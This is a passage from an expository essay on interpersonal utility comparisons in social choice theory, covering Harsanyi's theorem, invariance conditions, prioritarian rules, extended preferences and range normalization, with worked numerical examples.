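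Sen's result allowed people to have any utilities at all, whereas the vNM utility of a coin toss has to be the average of the utilities of its outcomes. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* proves the same impossibility with this restriction. The proof first shows that, for some choice of weights, the rule must rank one option above another whenever its weighted sum of utilities is higher. If two people both have positive weights, we can choose two options about which they disagree, and multiply the utilities of the person who prefers the option with the lower sum until that option has the higher sum, which is how y overtook x in the garden example. Since a change of scale must not affect the ranking, only one person can have a positive weight, and that person is a dictator.

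The impossibility disappears if utilities can be compared between people. If gains are comparable but levels are not, d'Aspremont and Gevers prove that adding up utilities is the only rule that satisfies binary independence, the stronger unanimity condition and impartiality, which requires the ranking to stay the same when people swap places. If levels are comparable but gains are not, a rule that gives priority to the worst-off can meet the same conditions.

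Researchers disagree about which of Arrow's conditions to give up. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, think the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use richer information about utility. Baccelli reports that many other theorists would rather drop binary independence, since a rule can then use a person's best and worst options to set that person's utility scale. Baccelli doesn't regard these as opposite remedies. Ratios of utility differences are already comparable between people, and dropping binary independence lets a rule use them.

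If utilities have a fixed zero, so that only their units are arbitrary, and everyone's utilities are positive, society can also rank options by the product of utilities. In the garden example, the product is 3 for x and 2 for y. Tripling Bob's utilities changes the products to 9 and 6, so x still ranks higher. This rule doesn't work for ordinary vNM utilities because their zeros are arbitrary too.

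### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow looked for a rule that would work for every possible society. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, began with one group of people whose preferences are given. He assumed that each person's preferences between gambles satisfy the vNM axioms, and that society's do as well. He also assumed that if everyone is indifferent between two gambles, society ranks them equally. It follows that a vNM utility function for society, W, must be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant. For Ann and Bob,

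W = w₁u(Ann) + w₂u(Bob) + k.

If Ann gives a garden plan v a utility of 2 and Bob gives it 1.5, each of them is indifferent between v and an even chance of x or y, so society must be indifferent too. Because society also follows the expected-utility rule, W(v) must be the average of W(x) and W(y). The same reasoning applies to other odds and other options. On a graph with Ann's utility on one axis and Bob's on the other, W must therefore change at a constant rate along every straight line, which makes it a weighted sum of their utilities plus a constant.

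The assumption about indifference allows weights to be zero or negative. If both weights were −1, society would rank y above z, although Ann and Bob both prefer z. Under the stronger form of unanimity, we can always choose positive weights.

Although its assumptions look modest, this result rules out, for instance, ranking gambles by the expected utility of whoever turns out worst off, because that isn't a weighted sum. But it doesn't determine the weights, and on the scales we have been using, the ranking of the three plans depends on how Bob's weight compares with Ann's.

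| Bob's weight divided by Ann's | Social ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Less than ½ | x, z, y |
| Between ½ and 2 | z, x, y |
| More than 2 | z, y, x |

All three rankings satisfy every one of Harsanyi's assumptions. They agree only that z is better than y, which unanimity had already established.

### Choosing weights is choosing units

Suppose society gives Ann and Bob a weight of 1 each on the original scales. If we then triple Bob's utilities, we can keep the same social ranking by cutting his weight to ⅓, because

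1 × u(Bob) = ⅓ × 3u(Bob).

If we multiply a person's utilities by a positive number, we must divide their weight by the same number to keep society's ranking the same. "Ann and Bob have equal weights" is therefore meaningless until we choose a unit for each of them. We can also make any set of positive weights equal by changing the units. If Bob's weight is 5 and Ann's is 1, multiplying Bob's utilities by 5 gives both people a weight of 1 and leaves society's ranking unchanged. Choosing units and then adding the utilities is equivalent to keeping the original units and choosing weights.

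That decision concerns how to trade one person's gain against another's loss. Compared with x for certain, an even chance of y or z is worse for Ann by 1.5 and better for Bob by 1.5. If society is indifferent between the two, the weights on the original scales must be equal. If it prefers the gamble, Bob's weight must be higher. Society's judgement therefore constrains the relative weights, but Ann's and Bob's preferences don't determine which judgement it should make. This leaves open whether some other kind of evidence could.

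Even society's preferences don't always determine the weights. If x and y were the only plans, weights of 1 and 1 would put x ahead of y by 2 − 1 = 1, and weights of 2 for Ann and 3 for Bob would also put it ahead by 4 − 3 = 1. Ann and Bob's preferences over these two plans are exact opposites, so only the difference between her weighted gain and his weighted loss matters. When z is included, the two sets of weights give different results, since the first puts z ahead of x by 1 and the second by 4.

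Sen also objected, separately from the doubt about whether vNM utility measures welfare, that the weights in the 1955 theorem can depend on the preferences we start with. If Bob's tastes changed, the theorem would let society give him a different weight. Utilitarians have traditionally wanted a rule, fixed in advance, that counts everyone equally.

*Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* answers this objection with a version of the theorem that covers every possible set of vNM utility functions at once. Adding binary independence forces the weights to be the same for every set, leaving only their overall size arbitrary. Impartiality then gives each person equal weight. But the rule depends on utility functions rather than preferences, so if Bob's utilities triple while his preferences stay the same, the weights don't fall to compensate, and y overtakes x. Equal weights are therefore fair only if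 Ann's and Bob's utilities are already measured in a common unit.

No assumption in this version mentions a common unit, but the paper shows that one enters through the vNM independence axiom for society. Suppose we mix x and y each half and half with the same third option. This halves Ann's and Bob's utilities for x and y, then adds a constant that can differ between the two people. The independence axiom requires society to rank the two mixtures as it ranked x and y. So the ranking must stay the same when each person's zero changes separately and when both units change by the same factor, which are exactly the changes that unit comparability permits. Nothing similar requires the ranking to stay the same when only Bob's unit changes.

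Another approach is to assume comparisons between people explicitly. In *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas present Harsanyi's result assuming impartiality and a single ordering that compares welfare both within and between people. The comparisons of individual welfare then determine the social ranking completely. No weights are left to choose, because the ordering already fixes how Ann's gains compare with Bob's.

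## Must a social ranking ignore every change of scale?

Social choice theorists turn the invariance criterion into a condition on rules for ranking options. If two sets of utility functions differ only by a permitted change of scale, the rule must rank the options the same way for both. Both Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem to vNM utility and d'Aspremont and Gevers's argument for adding up utilities depend on this condition.

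In *Utils and Shmutils*, Nebel (2021) explains the condition's appeal with two imaginary units of welfare. Suppose that 1 util equals 3 shmutils, so that an option giving Ann and Bob 2 utils each gives them 6 shmutils each. Suppose also that a rule ranks 2 and 2 above 1 and 4, but ranks 6 and 6 below 3 and 12, the same options in shmutils. To know which option is better, we would have to know whether welfare really comes in utils or shmutils, which is as absurd as agreeing to run a distance in miles but refusing to run it in kilometres.

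If welfare has a real zero but no natural unit, this argument seems to show that multiplying everyone's welfare by the same positive number must never change the ranking. Nebel calls this requirement multiplicative invariance.

### A new unit or a real change?

In 1977, Sen noticed a problem with such conditions. If everyone's numbers double, the unit may have halved, or everyone may be twice as well off. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, argue that a good rule might respond to the change in well-being but not to the change of unit.

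Suppose a person's welfare is the length of their life. Society wants everyone to live for at least 25 years. If anyone would die before 25 under either of two plans, society chooses the plan whose shortest life is longer. Otherwise, it chooses the plan with more years of life in total.

| | Ann and Bob under x | Ann and Bob under y | Minimum | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original lives, in years | 20 and 35 | 25 and 25 | 25 | y |
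| Lives twice as long, in years | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | 25 | x |
| Original lives, in half-years | 40 and 70 | 50 and 50 | 50 | y |

When lives double in length, Ann loses 10 years instead of 5 in the move from y to x, and Bob gains 20 instead of 10. But Ann no longer falls below the 25-year minimum, so the ranking depends on the totals, and x wins by 110 years to 100. Counting the original lives in half-years produces the same four numbers, but the minimum also changes from 25 to 50, so y still wins.

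This rule doesn't depend on the unit, yet the standard conditions exclude it. Invariance requires the original lives to get the same ranking in years and in half-years. The original lives in half-years have the same numbers as the doubled lives in years, so binary independence requires the same ranking for both. Together, these conditions imply that doubling the length of everyone's life can't change the ranking.

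Morreau and Weymark keep invariance for changes of unit but restrict binary independence to comparisons on the same scale. Their rules take as input both the numbers and a scale that specifies what the numbers mean. Theorists can then choose any ranking for one scale, and invariance only determines the equivalent rankings on the others. Nebel objects that this abandons the search for a single rule that works on every scale. He would rather attach the units to the numbers, as physicists do.

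### What changes for prioritarianism

A prioritarian rule applies a function g to each person's welfare and adds up the results. The function always rises, but less and less steeply, so a gain counts for more if it goes to someone worse off. Matthew Adler, whose book *Measuring Social Welfare* Nebel is reviewing, accepts both prioritarianism and multiplicative invariance. This commits him to a family of functions named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

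g(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ),

where w is a person's welfare and γ is a positive number. If γ is 1, g is the logarithm instead. If γ is ½, g is twice the square root of welfare.

These functions fail for lives that are worse than the zero level. A function that takes the square root of utility is undefined for these lives, because negative numbers have no real square root. If γ is 3, g is defined for negative numbers, but it falls as they rise towards zero, so the rule ranks an outcome higher when people with such lives become worse off.

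Putting the zero at the lowest welfare level under any available option doesn't help, because adding an option that nobody wants can then reverse the ranking of two others. Suppose Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give each of them 1 unit or give Bob alone 3. The square roots of 1 and 1 add up to 2, and those of 0 and 3 to about 1.73, so helping both is better. Now add an option that makes both people 100 units worse off. Measured from the new zero, helping both puts Ann and Bob at 101 each, while helping only Bob puts Ann at 100 and Bob at 103. The sums of the square roots are now about 20.10 and 20.15, so helping only Bob is better.

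No continuous prioritarian rule can satisfy multiplicative invariance if welfare can be negative. ("Continuous" means that sufficiently small changes in welfare can't reverse a strict ranking.) Nebel's proof starts with four people at 0. If Ann gains 1, some loss for Bob, say ½, exactly cancels her gain. By multiplicative invariance, a loss of 1 for Bob must then exactly cancel a gain of 2 for Ann. A prioritarian would prefer to spread these changes out, so that two people gain 1 each and two lose ½ each. That must therefore be better than leaving everyone at 0. But it is also the original exchange made twice, and if people unaffected by a change have no influence on the ranking, making the exchange twice is exactly as good as leaving everyone at 0. The same contradiction follows whatever loss cancels Ann's first gain.

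Prioritarians can avoid the contradiction by giving up multiplicative invariance. The Kolm–Pollak rule uses

g(w) = −e^(−w/c),

which works for positive and negative welfare. Nebel's point is that c must be an amount of welfare, such as 4 utils, and not the bare number 4. Suppose an equal plan gives Ann and Bob 2 utils each, and an unequal plan gives them 1 and 4.

| | Equal plan | Unequal plan | c | Sums of g | Better plan |
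|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original welfare | 2 and 2 | 1 and 4 | 4 | −1.213 and −1.147 | Unequal |
| Welfare doubled | 4 and 4 | 2 and 8 | 4 | −0.736 and −0.742 | Equal |
| Unit halved | 4 and 4 | 2 and 8 | 8 | −1.213 and −1.147 | Unequal |

Doubling everyone's welfare widens the gap between Ann and Bob relative to c, which increases the priority Ann gets under the unequal plan. Halving the unit instead doubles the numbers for both welfare and c, so every ratio w/c stays the same and the ranking can't change.

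The rule doesn't need a natural unit of welfare, just as exponential growth doesn't need a natural unit of time. Suppose trees start at 1 metre and double in height every year. If one tree grows for one year and another for two, their average height is 3 metres, while two trees that each grow for a year and nine months average about 3.4. If all four grow for twelve times as long, the first pair has the higher average. The growth formula contains a constant, the doubling time, which we can write as either one year or twelve months.

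Multiplicative invariance excludes other views too. Critical-level utilitarians think that adding a person makes an outcome better only if that person's welfare is above some positive level. If the level is fixed at 5, adding someone at 1 is bad, but after everyone's welfare is multiplied by ten, adding the same person at 10 is good. Some egalitarians judge inequality by the gaps between people instead of the ratios, and multiplying everyone's welfare by ten widens the gaps. The economist Serge-Christophe Kolm gave the example of the French strikes of May 1968, which ended with the same percentage rise for everyone. The radicals felt cheated because labourers on £80 a month got £10 more, while executives on £800 got £100 more.

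These views may be wrong, but Nebel thinks their opponents need ethical arguments against them. The lack of a natural unit isn't enough.

### Ranking welfare without numbers

Nebel (2023), in *Ethics without numbers*, defines social rules without using numbers. Nebel treats how well Ann's life goes as a property of her life, as length is a property of a rod. A social rule ranks distributions, which list one such property for each person. Theorists then state which comparisons make sense, such as whether one level is higher than another or one gap is bigger than another. They can assign numbers afterwards, for convenience.

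A change of unit has no effect on a distribution described in this way. If everyone's welfare doubles, the distribution changes, and requiring the same ranking is an ethical claim.

This also gives us reason to reconsider the case in which we can't compare Ann's welfare with Bob's at all. Nebel describes a rule that picks one welfare gap for each person as a standard, measures that person's gains and losses as multiples of it, and adds up the results. In the garden example, moving from x to y lowered Ann's utility by 2 and raised Bob's by 1. If each person's standard gap is 2 on their original scale, Ann loses one standard gap and Bob gains half of one, so x is better. Tripling Bob's numbers turns his gain into 3 and his standard gap into 6, so he still gains half a standard gap. But if Bob's gain really were three times as big, it would be one and a half standard gaps, and y would be better.

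This rule has no dictator and works whatever units we use, a combination that Sen's theorem seemed to exclude. But if Bob's standard gap were 0.5 instead of 2, his original gain would count as two standard gaps and y would win. Choosing the gaps therefore amounts to choosing Harsanyi's weights.

### What defenders of invariance can answer

Nebel identifies a single principle behind all the invariance conditions: the social ranking must stay the same if everyone's welfare changes in a way that preserves every relation between welfare levels. Doubling everyone's welfare is such a change when the relations are order and addition.

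One defence of this principle is that nobody could detect a change of scale. Perhaps we can judge how well off someone is only by comparison with other people or other options, and doubling every utility would not change those comparisons. If the ranking depended on such a change, we might never know the correct ranking. Nebel sees no reason why we should always be able to know it, and points out that unanimity would still settle some cases.

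A bolder defence is that there is no change to detect. Some philosophers of physics argue that it is impossible for everything to have had twice its actual mass, because only mass ratios are real. Nebel replies that physicists already know the laws that make such a doubling undetectable, whereas the laws of ethics are what this debate is about. If it matters whether people reach some minimum level of welfare, doubling everyone's welfare could change which plan is better.

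For vNM utility, though, the bolder defence is hard to reject. If Bob's utilities represent only his preferences between gambles, tripling them changes nothing that they represent, so there is no real change for a rule to reflect. The lifespan example works because the length of a year doesn't depend on what Ann and Bob prefer. Anyone who uses Morreau and Weymark's objection therefore has to explain what welfare is, beyond a ranking of gambles, that would allow everyone to have twice as much of it.

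Defenders can also appeal to simplicity. The Kolm–Pollak rule needs the constant c, and no one has independent evidence of its size. Nebel accepts this as a reason to prefer rules without such constants, but not a decisive one. He notes that physicists accept a gravitational constant because their best theory needs it. He also admits that some violations of invariance are absurd. For example, choosing an arbitrary utility function for each person and adding up the results is like ranking objects by the sum of their mass in grams and their height in inches.

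### Which results survive

Without the invariance condition, impartiality and the stronger form of unanimity no longer single out the sum of utilities. Morreau and Weymark show that, on a shared scale, the two conditions imply only that swapping people's positions makes no difference and that a gain for one person is an improvement if no one else loses. Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem also fails. Arrow's original theorem still holds for rules that use only people's rankings.

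Harsanyi's 1955 theorem also still holds, since it doesn't involve comparing two sets of utility functions. So does the theorem that a rule ranks options only by their distributions of welfare if it satisfies binary independence and treats two options as equally good when everyone is equally well off under both. Nebel proves the second theorem without assuming that numbers can represent welfare.

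Utilitarians can replace invariance with a stronger form of impartiality, on which only the sizes of people's gains and losses matter, not who has them or how well off those people are. Together with the stronger unanimity condition, this implies that we should add up gains and losses. Nebel concedes that the new premise is very close to the conclusion. His *Extensive measurement in social choice* gives a less direct argument, for welfare that people can meaningfully add. It derives classical utilitarianism from unanimity, impartiality, a form of independence, and the assumption that the social ranking obeys the same axioms of joining and comparing as individual welfare.

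### What has to be comparable?

The Borda count gives an option one point for every option that a person ranks below it. In the garden example, Ann ranks the plans x, z, y and Bob ranks them z, y, x, so z gets 3 points, x gets 2 and y gets 1. No increasing change to either person's utilities affects these scores, so the Borda count satisfies even the strictest invariance condition. It also has no dictator. Baccelli discusses it as a well-known counterexample to a view many theorists once drew from Arrow's theorem, that social choice is impossible unless we can compare people's welfare.

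The rule violates binary independence. Without z, x and y would get one point each. With z included, x beats y because z lies between them in Ann's ranking but not in Bob's. So the rule still compares how many plans each person places between two others, and that number needn't reflect how much the plans matter to them.

Baccelli therefore revises the old claim to say that a rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator must compare either people's welfare or some other information about them. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Peter Hammond had dismissed a similar claim as not very profound, since even choosing a dictator involves comparing something. Baccelli thinks they miss that the main escapes from Arrow's theorem all let a rule make some comparison between people. On this view, invariance conditions are sound, but theorists have applied them too narrowly. For the Borda count, one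 can state such a condition for the scores instead of the utilities.

Baccelli and Nebel disagree about rules that set a welfare threshold for each person and rank options by how many people are above their own thresholds. Baccelli treats whether a person is above their threshold as information that we can compare between people. Nebel denies that this compares their welfare. We can say that one object is hotter than boiling water and another is lighter than a kilogram without comparing temperature with weight. Whoever is right, preferences between gambles don't determine where to set each person's threshold.

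## What could give different people a common unit?

Ann's and Bob's choices between gambles can't show how many of Ann's units equal one of Bob's, so the exchange rate has to come from somewhere else. The economist Lionel Robbins (1932) thought it could come only from a value judgement. He was attacking a popular argument for redistribution, which starts from the premise that the more people have of something, the less they value a little more of it. The argument concludes that a pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so moving it from the rich person to the poor one raises total utility. Robbins accepted the premise about one person's choices, but denied that it implies anything about how two people's utilities compare.

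If we disagree about whether someone prefers tea to coffee, we can ask them or watch what they choose. But suppose we disagree about whether A, with an income of £1,000, gets more satisfaction from an extra pound than B does with £2,000. Asking them won't help, because neither can look into the other's mind, and a blood test wouldn't measure satisfaction. Robbins imagined a man who insists that members of his caste get ten times as much satisfaction from the same income as members of a lower one. No observation would refute him, even if we find his claim hateful. William Stanley Jevons had made a similar point in 1871, in a passage that Levy and Peart (2016) quote in *The Inscrutability of the Mind*. He wrote that one mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but that we could never discover this if the ratio were the same for every feeling.

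Robbins called comparisons of utility between people "essentially normative", but didn't want people to stop making them. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, a comment first published in 1938, Robbins (1997) described the practical implications of the dispute as "very slender". His argument still requires anyone who proposes a common unit to say which part of the comparison is a fact about Ann and Bob, and which part is a judgement about how to treat them.

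### Imagining being someone else

Harsanyi hoped to get a common unit from extended preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. Being Ann, in this sense, includes having Ann's tastes. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, explain that if extended preferences cover gambles and satisfy the vNM conditions, they put everyone's situations on a single utility scale.

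Suppose Cara considers two coin tosses. In the first, she becomes either Ann or Bob and the garden follows plan x. In the second, she becomes either Ann or Bob and the garden follows plan y. If she is indifferent, then on her scale

u(Ann, x) + u(Bob, x) = u(Ann, y) + u(Bob, y),

so Ann's loss from moving to y equals Bob's gain. On the original scales Ann loses 2 and Bob gains 1. To put both people in Cara's unit, we must double Bob's utilities.

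Someone else might not share Cara's indifference. Harsanyi and Arrow replied that everyone has the same extended preferences if we describe the alternatives fully enough. According to Harsanyi, people's preferences differ because of causes such as genes and upbringing. If the description of each life includes those causes, nothing is left to make people rank the lives differently.

Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, shows where this goes wrong. Suppose that how much a person cares about comfort (c) and excitement (e) depends on their age (t):

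U = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e.

If c is 100, e is 10 and the logarithms are to base 10, U is 1.2 at age 20 and 1.5 at age 50. This doesn't mean that the person would rather be 50, because multiplying U by 100/t preserves their preferences at every age but changes the numbers to 6 at age 20 and 3 at age 50. The formula ranks combinations of comfort and excitement separately for each age, and doesn't rank the ages. Harsanyi's universal formula likewise ranks lives separately for each set of causes. Even when upbringing is listed as part of the lives being ranked, a person's actual upbringing still affects how they rank them. Broome would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, and expects a financial adviser to prefer the reverse.

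Greaves and Lederman use a similar pair, Olga, who values academic work, and Neil, who values a banker's earnings. Each ranks careers by their own values, even when imagining being the other person. Suppose also that everyone would rather be Olga as a banker than Neil as a banker, and rather be Neil as an academic than Olga as an academic, perhaps because each has more talent for the career they don't want. If we respect people's preferences about their own lives as well as unanimous extended preferences, we get a circle:

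- Olga is better off as an academic than as a banker, because she prefers it.
- Olga as a banker is better off than Neil as a banker, because everyone agrees.
- Neil is better off as a banker than as an academic, because he prefers it.
- Neil as an academic is better off than Olga as an academic, because everyone agrees.

We could avoid the circle by requiring everyone to defer to Olga about lives as Olga, and to Neil about lives as Neil. But Greaves and Lederman find no good argument that rational people must defer in this way, unless we also require their preferences to fit the facts about who is better off. On this theory, those facts themselves come from preferences. They argue that a weak version of this requirement leaves a great many lives incomparable, and a strong version leaves the link between preferences and well-being without a proper foundation.

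If extended preferences differ, we have to combine them. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) show that accepting only unanimous comparisons would leave a huge number of lives incomparable. They also note that if Harsanyi's theorem applies, the combined ranking is a weighted sum of individual extended utilities. We can use Cara's scale to compare Ann's unit with Bob's. But to combine Cara's scale with another observer's, we need weights for the two observers, so we again face the problem of comparing units between people.

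### Counting noticeable differences

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a unit in 1881: the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive. Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, develop the idea using ordinary choices. Most people can't tell when a cup of coffee has one more grain of sugar, but they can tell when it has one more spoonful. Indifference is therefore not transitive, contrary to the usual axioms. We can describe such a person with a utility function u and a threshold δ, so that they prefer one option to another exactly when its utility is higher by more than δ. Psychologists often set the threshold at the smallest difference that people detect 75% of the time.

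Thresholds for noticing a difference in utility provide a common unit because they rescale along with the utilities. Suppose Ann's threshold is 0.5 and Bob's is 0.2. If a change lowers Ann's utility by 2 and raises Bob's by 1, she loses four noticeable steps and he gains five. If we triple Bob's utilities, his gain becomes 3 and his threshold 0.6, so he still gains five steps.

To justify adding up the steps, Argenziano and Gilboa assume that society has a threshold too, and that each person cares only about their own goods. Under their main axiom, Consistency, if only one person's goods change, society prefers the change exactly when that person does. If a change raises Ann's utility by exactly one threshold, she would notice any larger change but no smaller one. The same is then true of society, so the change must raise society's utility by exactly society's own threshold. This also holds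 for one step for Bob, so a step counts equally whoever takes it. Argenziano and Gilboa prove that Consistency holds exactly when society's utility rises with each person's and, among allocations that differ by whole numbers of steps, equals a constant plus a weighted sum of individual utilities, with each person's weight inversely proportional to their threshold.

Half of the axiom is hard to dispute. It requires society to favour a change that one person wants and that affects nobody else. The other half requires society to ignore any change too small for the affected person to notice. Without this second half, society could give Bob's steps twice the weight of Ann's. The number of steps is a fact about perception, which meets part of Robbins's demand for evidence, but treating the steps as equal is still a judgement. Argenziano and Gilboa call this principle "one person, one jnd" (just-noticeable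 difference).

The judgement seems right in many cases. A disabled driver notices every extra hundred metres from a parking space, and a starving person notices a ten-cent piece of bread. But it doesn't seem right to give a connoisseur the fine wine just because the connoisseur detects many steps between it and a cheap one, while a novice detects few. Argenziano and Gilboa reply that novices can learn. In their two-period model, drinking good wine refines a person's taste, so it can be worth giving the novice some now to create more noticeable steps later. This reply doesn't apply to a novice who can't learn.

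The count also depends on the 75% convention. If we required people to detect a difference 90% of the time, Ann's threshold might rise to 1 and Bob's to 0.6. She would then lose two steps and he would gain about 1.7, which reverses the verdict. Noticeable steps also need not match vNM utility. A person might distinguish ten shades of paint and hardly care which one they get, but take great risks to avoid a single step in pain. Adding up steps would then differ from adding up vNM utilities, whatever unit we used for them.

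### Counting in money

Economists often count in money instead. Suppose Ann would accept £200 to give up plan x for plan y, and Bob would pay up to £300 for the change. If Bob pays Ann £250, both gain, and nobody has to compare their utilities. But the compensation test named after economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks requires only that Bob could pay. Ann may receive nothing, so to call the change an improvement we have to compare her loss with his gain.

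Greaves and Lederman argue that the test relies on the "highly implausible" assumption that an extra dollar adds the same amount to everyone's well-being, however rich they are. Pivato (2009) objects in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that counting in money favours the rich, who can outbid others because each dollar tends to matter less to them. If Bob would miss £300 no more than Ann would miss £100, his higher bid doesn't show that he has more at stake.

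This objection itself compares what money is worth to two people, which Robbins thought science couldn't do. Someone who agrees with Robbins can't present either "a pound matters less to Bob" or "a pound matters equally to both" as a scientific finding, so money is no more neutral than the other units.

### A commodity that need not exist

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, August 2026) generalizes the idea behind using money as a unit. It starts with people whose preferences are quasilinear, meaning that each person's utility is the amount they have of one good plus some function of the other goods. Suppose Ann's utility is her money in pounds plus 4 times the square root of her coffee in kilos, and Bob's is his money plus 10 times the square root of his coffee. They value coffee differently, but another £5 always raises either person's utility by 5, so for both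 of them a utility difference of 5 is the value of another £5.

A virtual commodity is a rule φ that plays the part of the extra pounds. For each amount t, it turns one state of society, x, into another, φₜ(x). Adding zero changes nothing, and adding t and then s is the same as adding t + s at once. The commodity need not be a physical good. Increasing everything in a basket by the same percentage can count as adding some, and so can moving probability from a bad prize to a good one. It is a unit for the utility function u if

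u(φₜ(x)) = u(x) + t

for every state x and every amount t that it is possible to add. A set of utility functions shares a unit if a single virtual commodity satisfies this equation for all of them.

Caradonna and Raines prove that every smooth utility function with no flat points has a unit of this kind, and it can have infinitely many, so the question is whether people share one. They share one if, at every state, some small change would raise everyone's utility at the same rate, and a technical condition also holds. If x and y were the only garden plans, Ann and Bob could not share a unit, because no change in the odds would please both. When people share a unit, d'Aspremont and Gevers's argument for adding up utilities applies.

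Two people with identical preferences can share a unit only if their utility functions differ by a constant. Even if one of them were a thousand times more sensitive than the other, a possibility Jevons raised, this method would give both the same unit. A shared unit shows only that a planner can consistently treat the utilities as amounts of the same thing, and Caradonna and Raines don't claim to measure what people feel.

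Their result about expected utility shows how much this requirement achieves. Suppose Ann, Bob and Dan will all receive the same prize, which is £0, £50 or £100. On vNM scales with £0 at 0 and £100 at 1, £50 has a utility of 0.8 for Ann, 0.3 for Bob and 0.5 for Dan. Ann prefers £50 for certain to an even chance of £0 or £100, Bob prefers the gamble, and Dan is indifferent. (The result covers only lotteries that give every prize some chance, but adding tiny chances would not change the rankings below.)

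One possible unit is a fixed shift of probability from £0 to £50. Shifting all the probability is worth 0.8 to Ann, 0.3 to Bob and 0.5 to Dan, so we divide their utilities by these numbers to make it worth 1 to each. Other shifts give other units. We could instead use an equal percentage increase in the chances of £50 and £100, with the extra probability taken from £0. Increasing both chances by 10% raises everyone's utility by 10%, which adds the same amount to the logarithm of each person's utility, so with this kind of unit we add up the logarithms.

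| Unit | Total for £50 | Total for the gamble | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift from £0 to £100 | 1.6 | 1.5 | £50 |
| Shift from £0 to £50 | 3 | 3.29 | Gamble |
| Shift from £50 to £100 | 5.43 | 4.21 | £50 |
| Same factor for £50 and £100 | −2.12 | −2.08 | Gamble |

The first three rows are weighted sums of the kind in Harsanyi's theorem. The first row is also relative utilitarianism, which adds up utilities after rescaling each person's to run from 0 to 1. The last row gives the same ranking as the Nash product, which multiplies people's gains over the worst prize. Caradonna and Raines prove that, if the set of preferences is rich enough, every ranking based on a shared unit is one of these types or a parametric combination of a shift and a change by a factor. With three prizes, three people who all value £50 differently make the set rich enough.

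Harsanyi's theorem lets society give Ann, Bob and Dan any positive weights, but a common unit restricts these weights. Dan's utility for each prize is 0.4 times Ann's plus 0.6 times Bob's, so his gain from any shift is the same mixture of their gains. Once we choose how Ann's unit compares with Bob's, Dan's unit is fixed too. Caradonna and Raines also use the result to answer the objection that vNM utilities are an arbitrary choice, since most other transformations of them can't share a unit.

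The result doesn't determine which shift to use, and the table shows that the choice can decide whether society prefers the £50 or the gamble. Anyone can describe a shift from £0 to £50 without knowing people's preferences, but the same is true of the other shifts. Using the £0 to £50 shift as the unit counts it as an equal gain for Ann and Bob, which raises the same objection as using pounds. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between the available units requires further economic or ethical considerations.

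Caradonna and Raines's test can still rule out a careless choice of unit. Economists often calculate how much money, at fixed prices, would give a household the same utility as it has now. Using the same prices for every household doesn't guarantee a common unit, as Caradonna and Raines show with an example of three households and two tax reforms that raise the same revenue. Adding up the money measures gives losses of 1.55 for reform A and 1.31 for reform B, so B looks better. If the unit is instead an equal percentage increase in everything a household consumes, the losses are 0.65 for A and 0.88 for B, so A is better. That unit is consistent, but it counts 1% more consumption equally for a household with an income of 2 and one with an income of 1, which an egalitarian might dispute.

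### Doing without an exact unit

Some decisions don't need an exact exchange rate between people's utilities. Amartya Sen asked whether Nero's gain from the burning of Rome could have outweighed the losses of all the other Romans. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, compares Zara, who is safe and healthy, with Juan, who is suffering in a concentration camp. Zara seems clearly better off, but if their circumstances were similar, we might have no idea who was.

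Pivato represents such judgements with an incomplete ordering of combinations of a mind and its circumstances, so some pairs are unranked. Sen's earlier version is easier to apply for utilitarian purposes. It allows a range of weights and ranks one option above another only if that option comes out ahead at every weight in the range. Suppose we know only that Bob's weight on the original scales is between 1 and 3 times Ann's. Plan y beats plan x if the ratio is above 2, so we can't rank those two. But plan z beats x whenever the ratio is above ½, so we can rank z above x, which unanimity alone would not allow. Plan z also beats y at any ratio, because Ann and Bob both prefer z to y. We can therefore choose z without knowing the exact ratio.

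Pivato argues that people can make at least rough comparisons between minds because they already compare their own minds at different times. An adult may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager, and someone deciding whether to have psychotherapy is choosing between future selves with different desires. Pivato finds it plausible that people who can make these comparisons can also make some comparisons with others. But memory connects a person to their past self, and Juan and Zara have no such connection. Robbins's caste member could also accept all of this and still insist on the factor of ten.

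Pivato distinguishes two possible explanations for the gaps in the ordering. There may be an exact exchange rate that we don't know, in which case better evidence could narrow the range of 1 to 3 until it settles whether y beats x. Or there may be no exact rate, in which case the choice between x and y would stay open even if we knew everything about Ann and Bob.

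## What happens if everyone's utility is set to run from 0 to 1?

One way to get an exact exchange rate is to count the gap between each person's worst and best options as one unit. This is range normalization, also called the zero-one rule. It replaces a person's utility u(x) for each option x with

v(x) = (u(x) − min) / (max − min),

where min and max are that person's lowest and highest utilities over the options. The worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1.

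The result is the same whichever equivalent utility function we start from, because it is a ratio of utility differences.

In the garden example, both people's utilities run from 1 to 3.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, original | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Bob, original | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ann, from 0 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Bob, from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Total after rescaling** | **1** | **0.5** | **1.5** |

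Tripling Bob's original utilities gives 3, 6 and 9, which rescale to 0, 0.5 and 1 again, so tripling them no longer lets y overtake x. Relative utilitarianism ranks options by the totals of the rescaled utilities, so it puts z first, then x, then y. In terms of Harsanyi's theorem, it gives each person a weight of 1 divided by the range of their original utilities. If someone is indifferent between all the options, their range is zero and the formula is undefined, so by convention their utility is set to 0 for every option.

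### The axioms of Dhillon and Mertens

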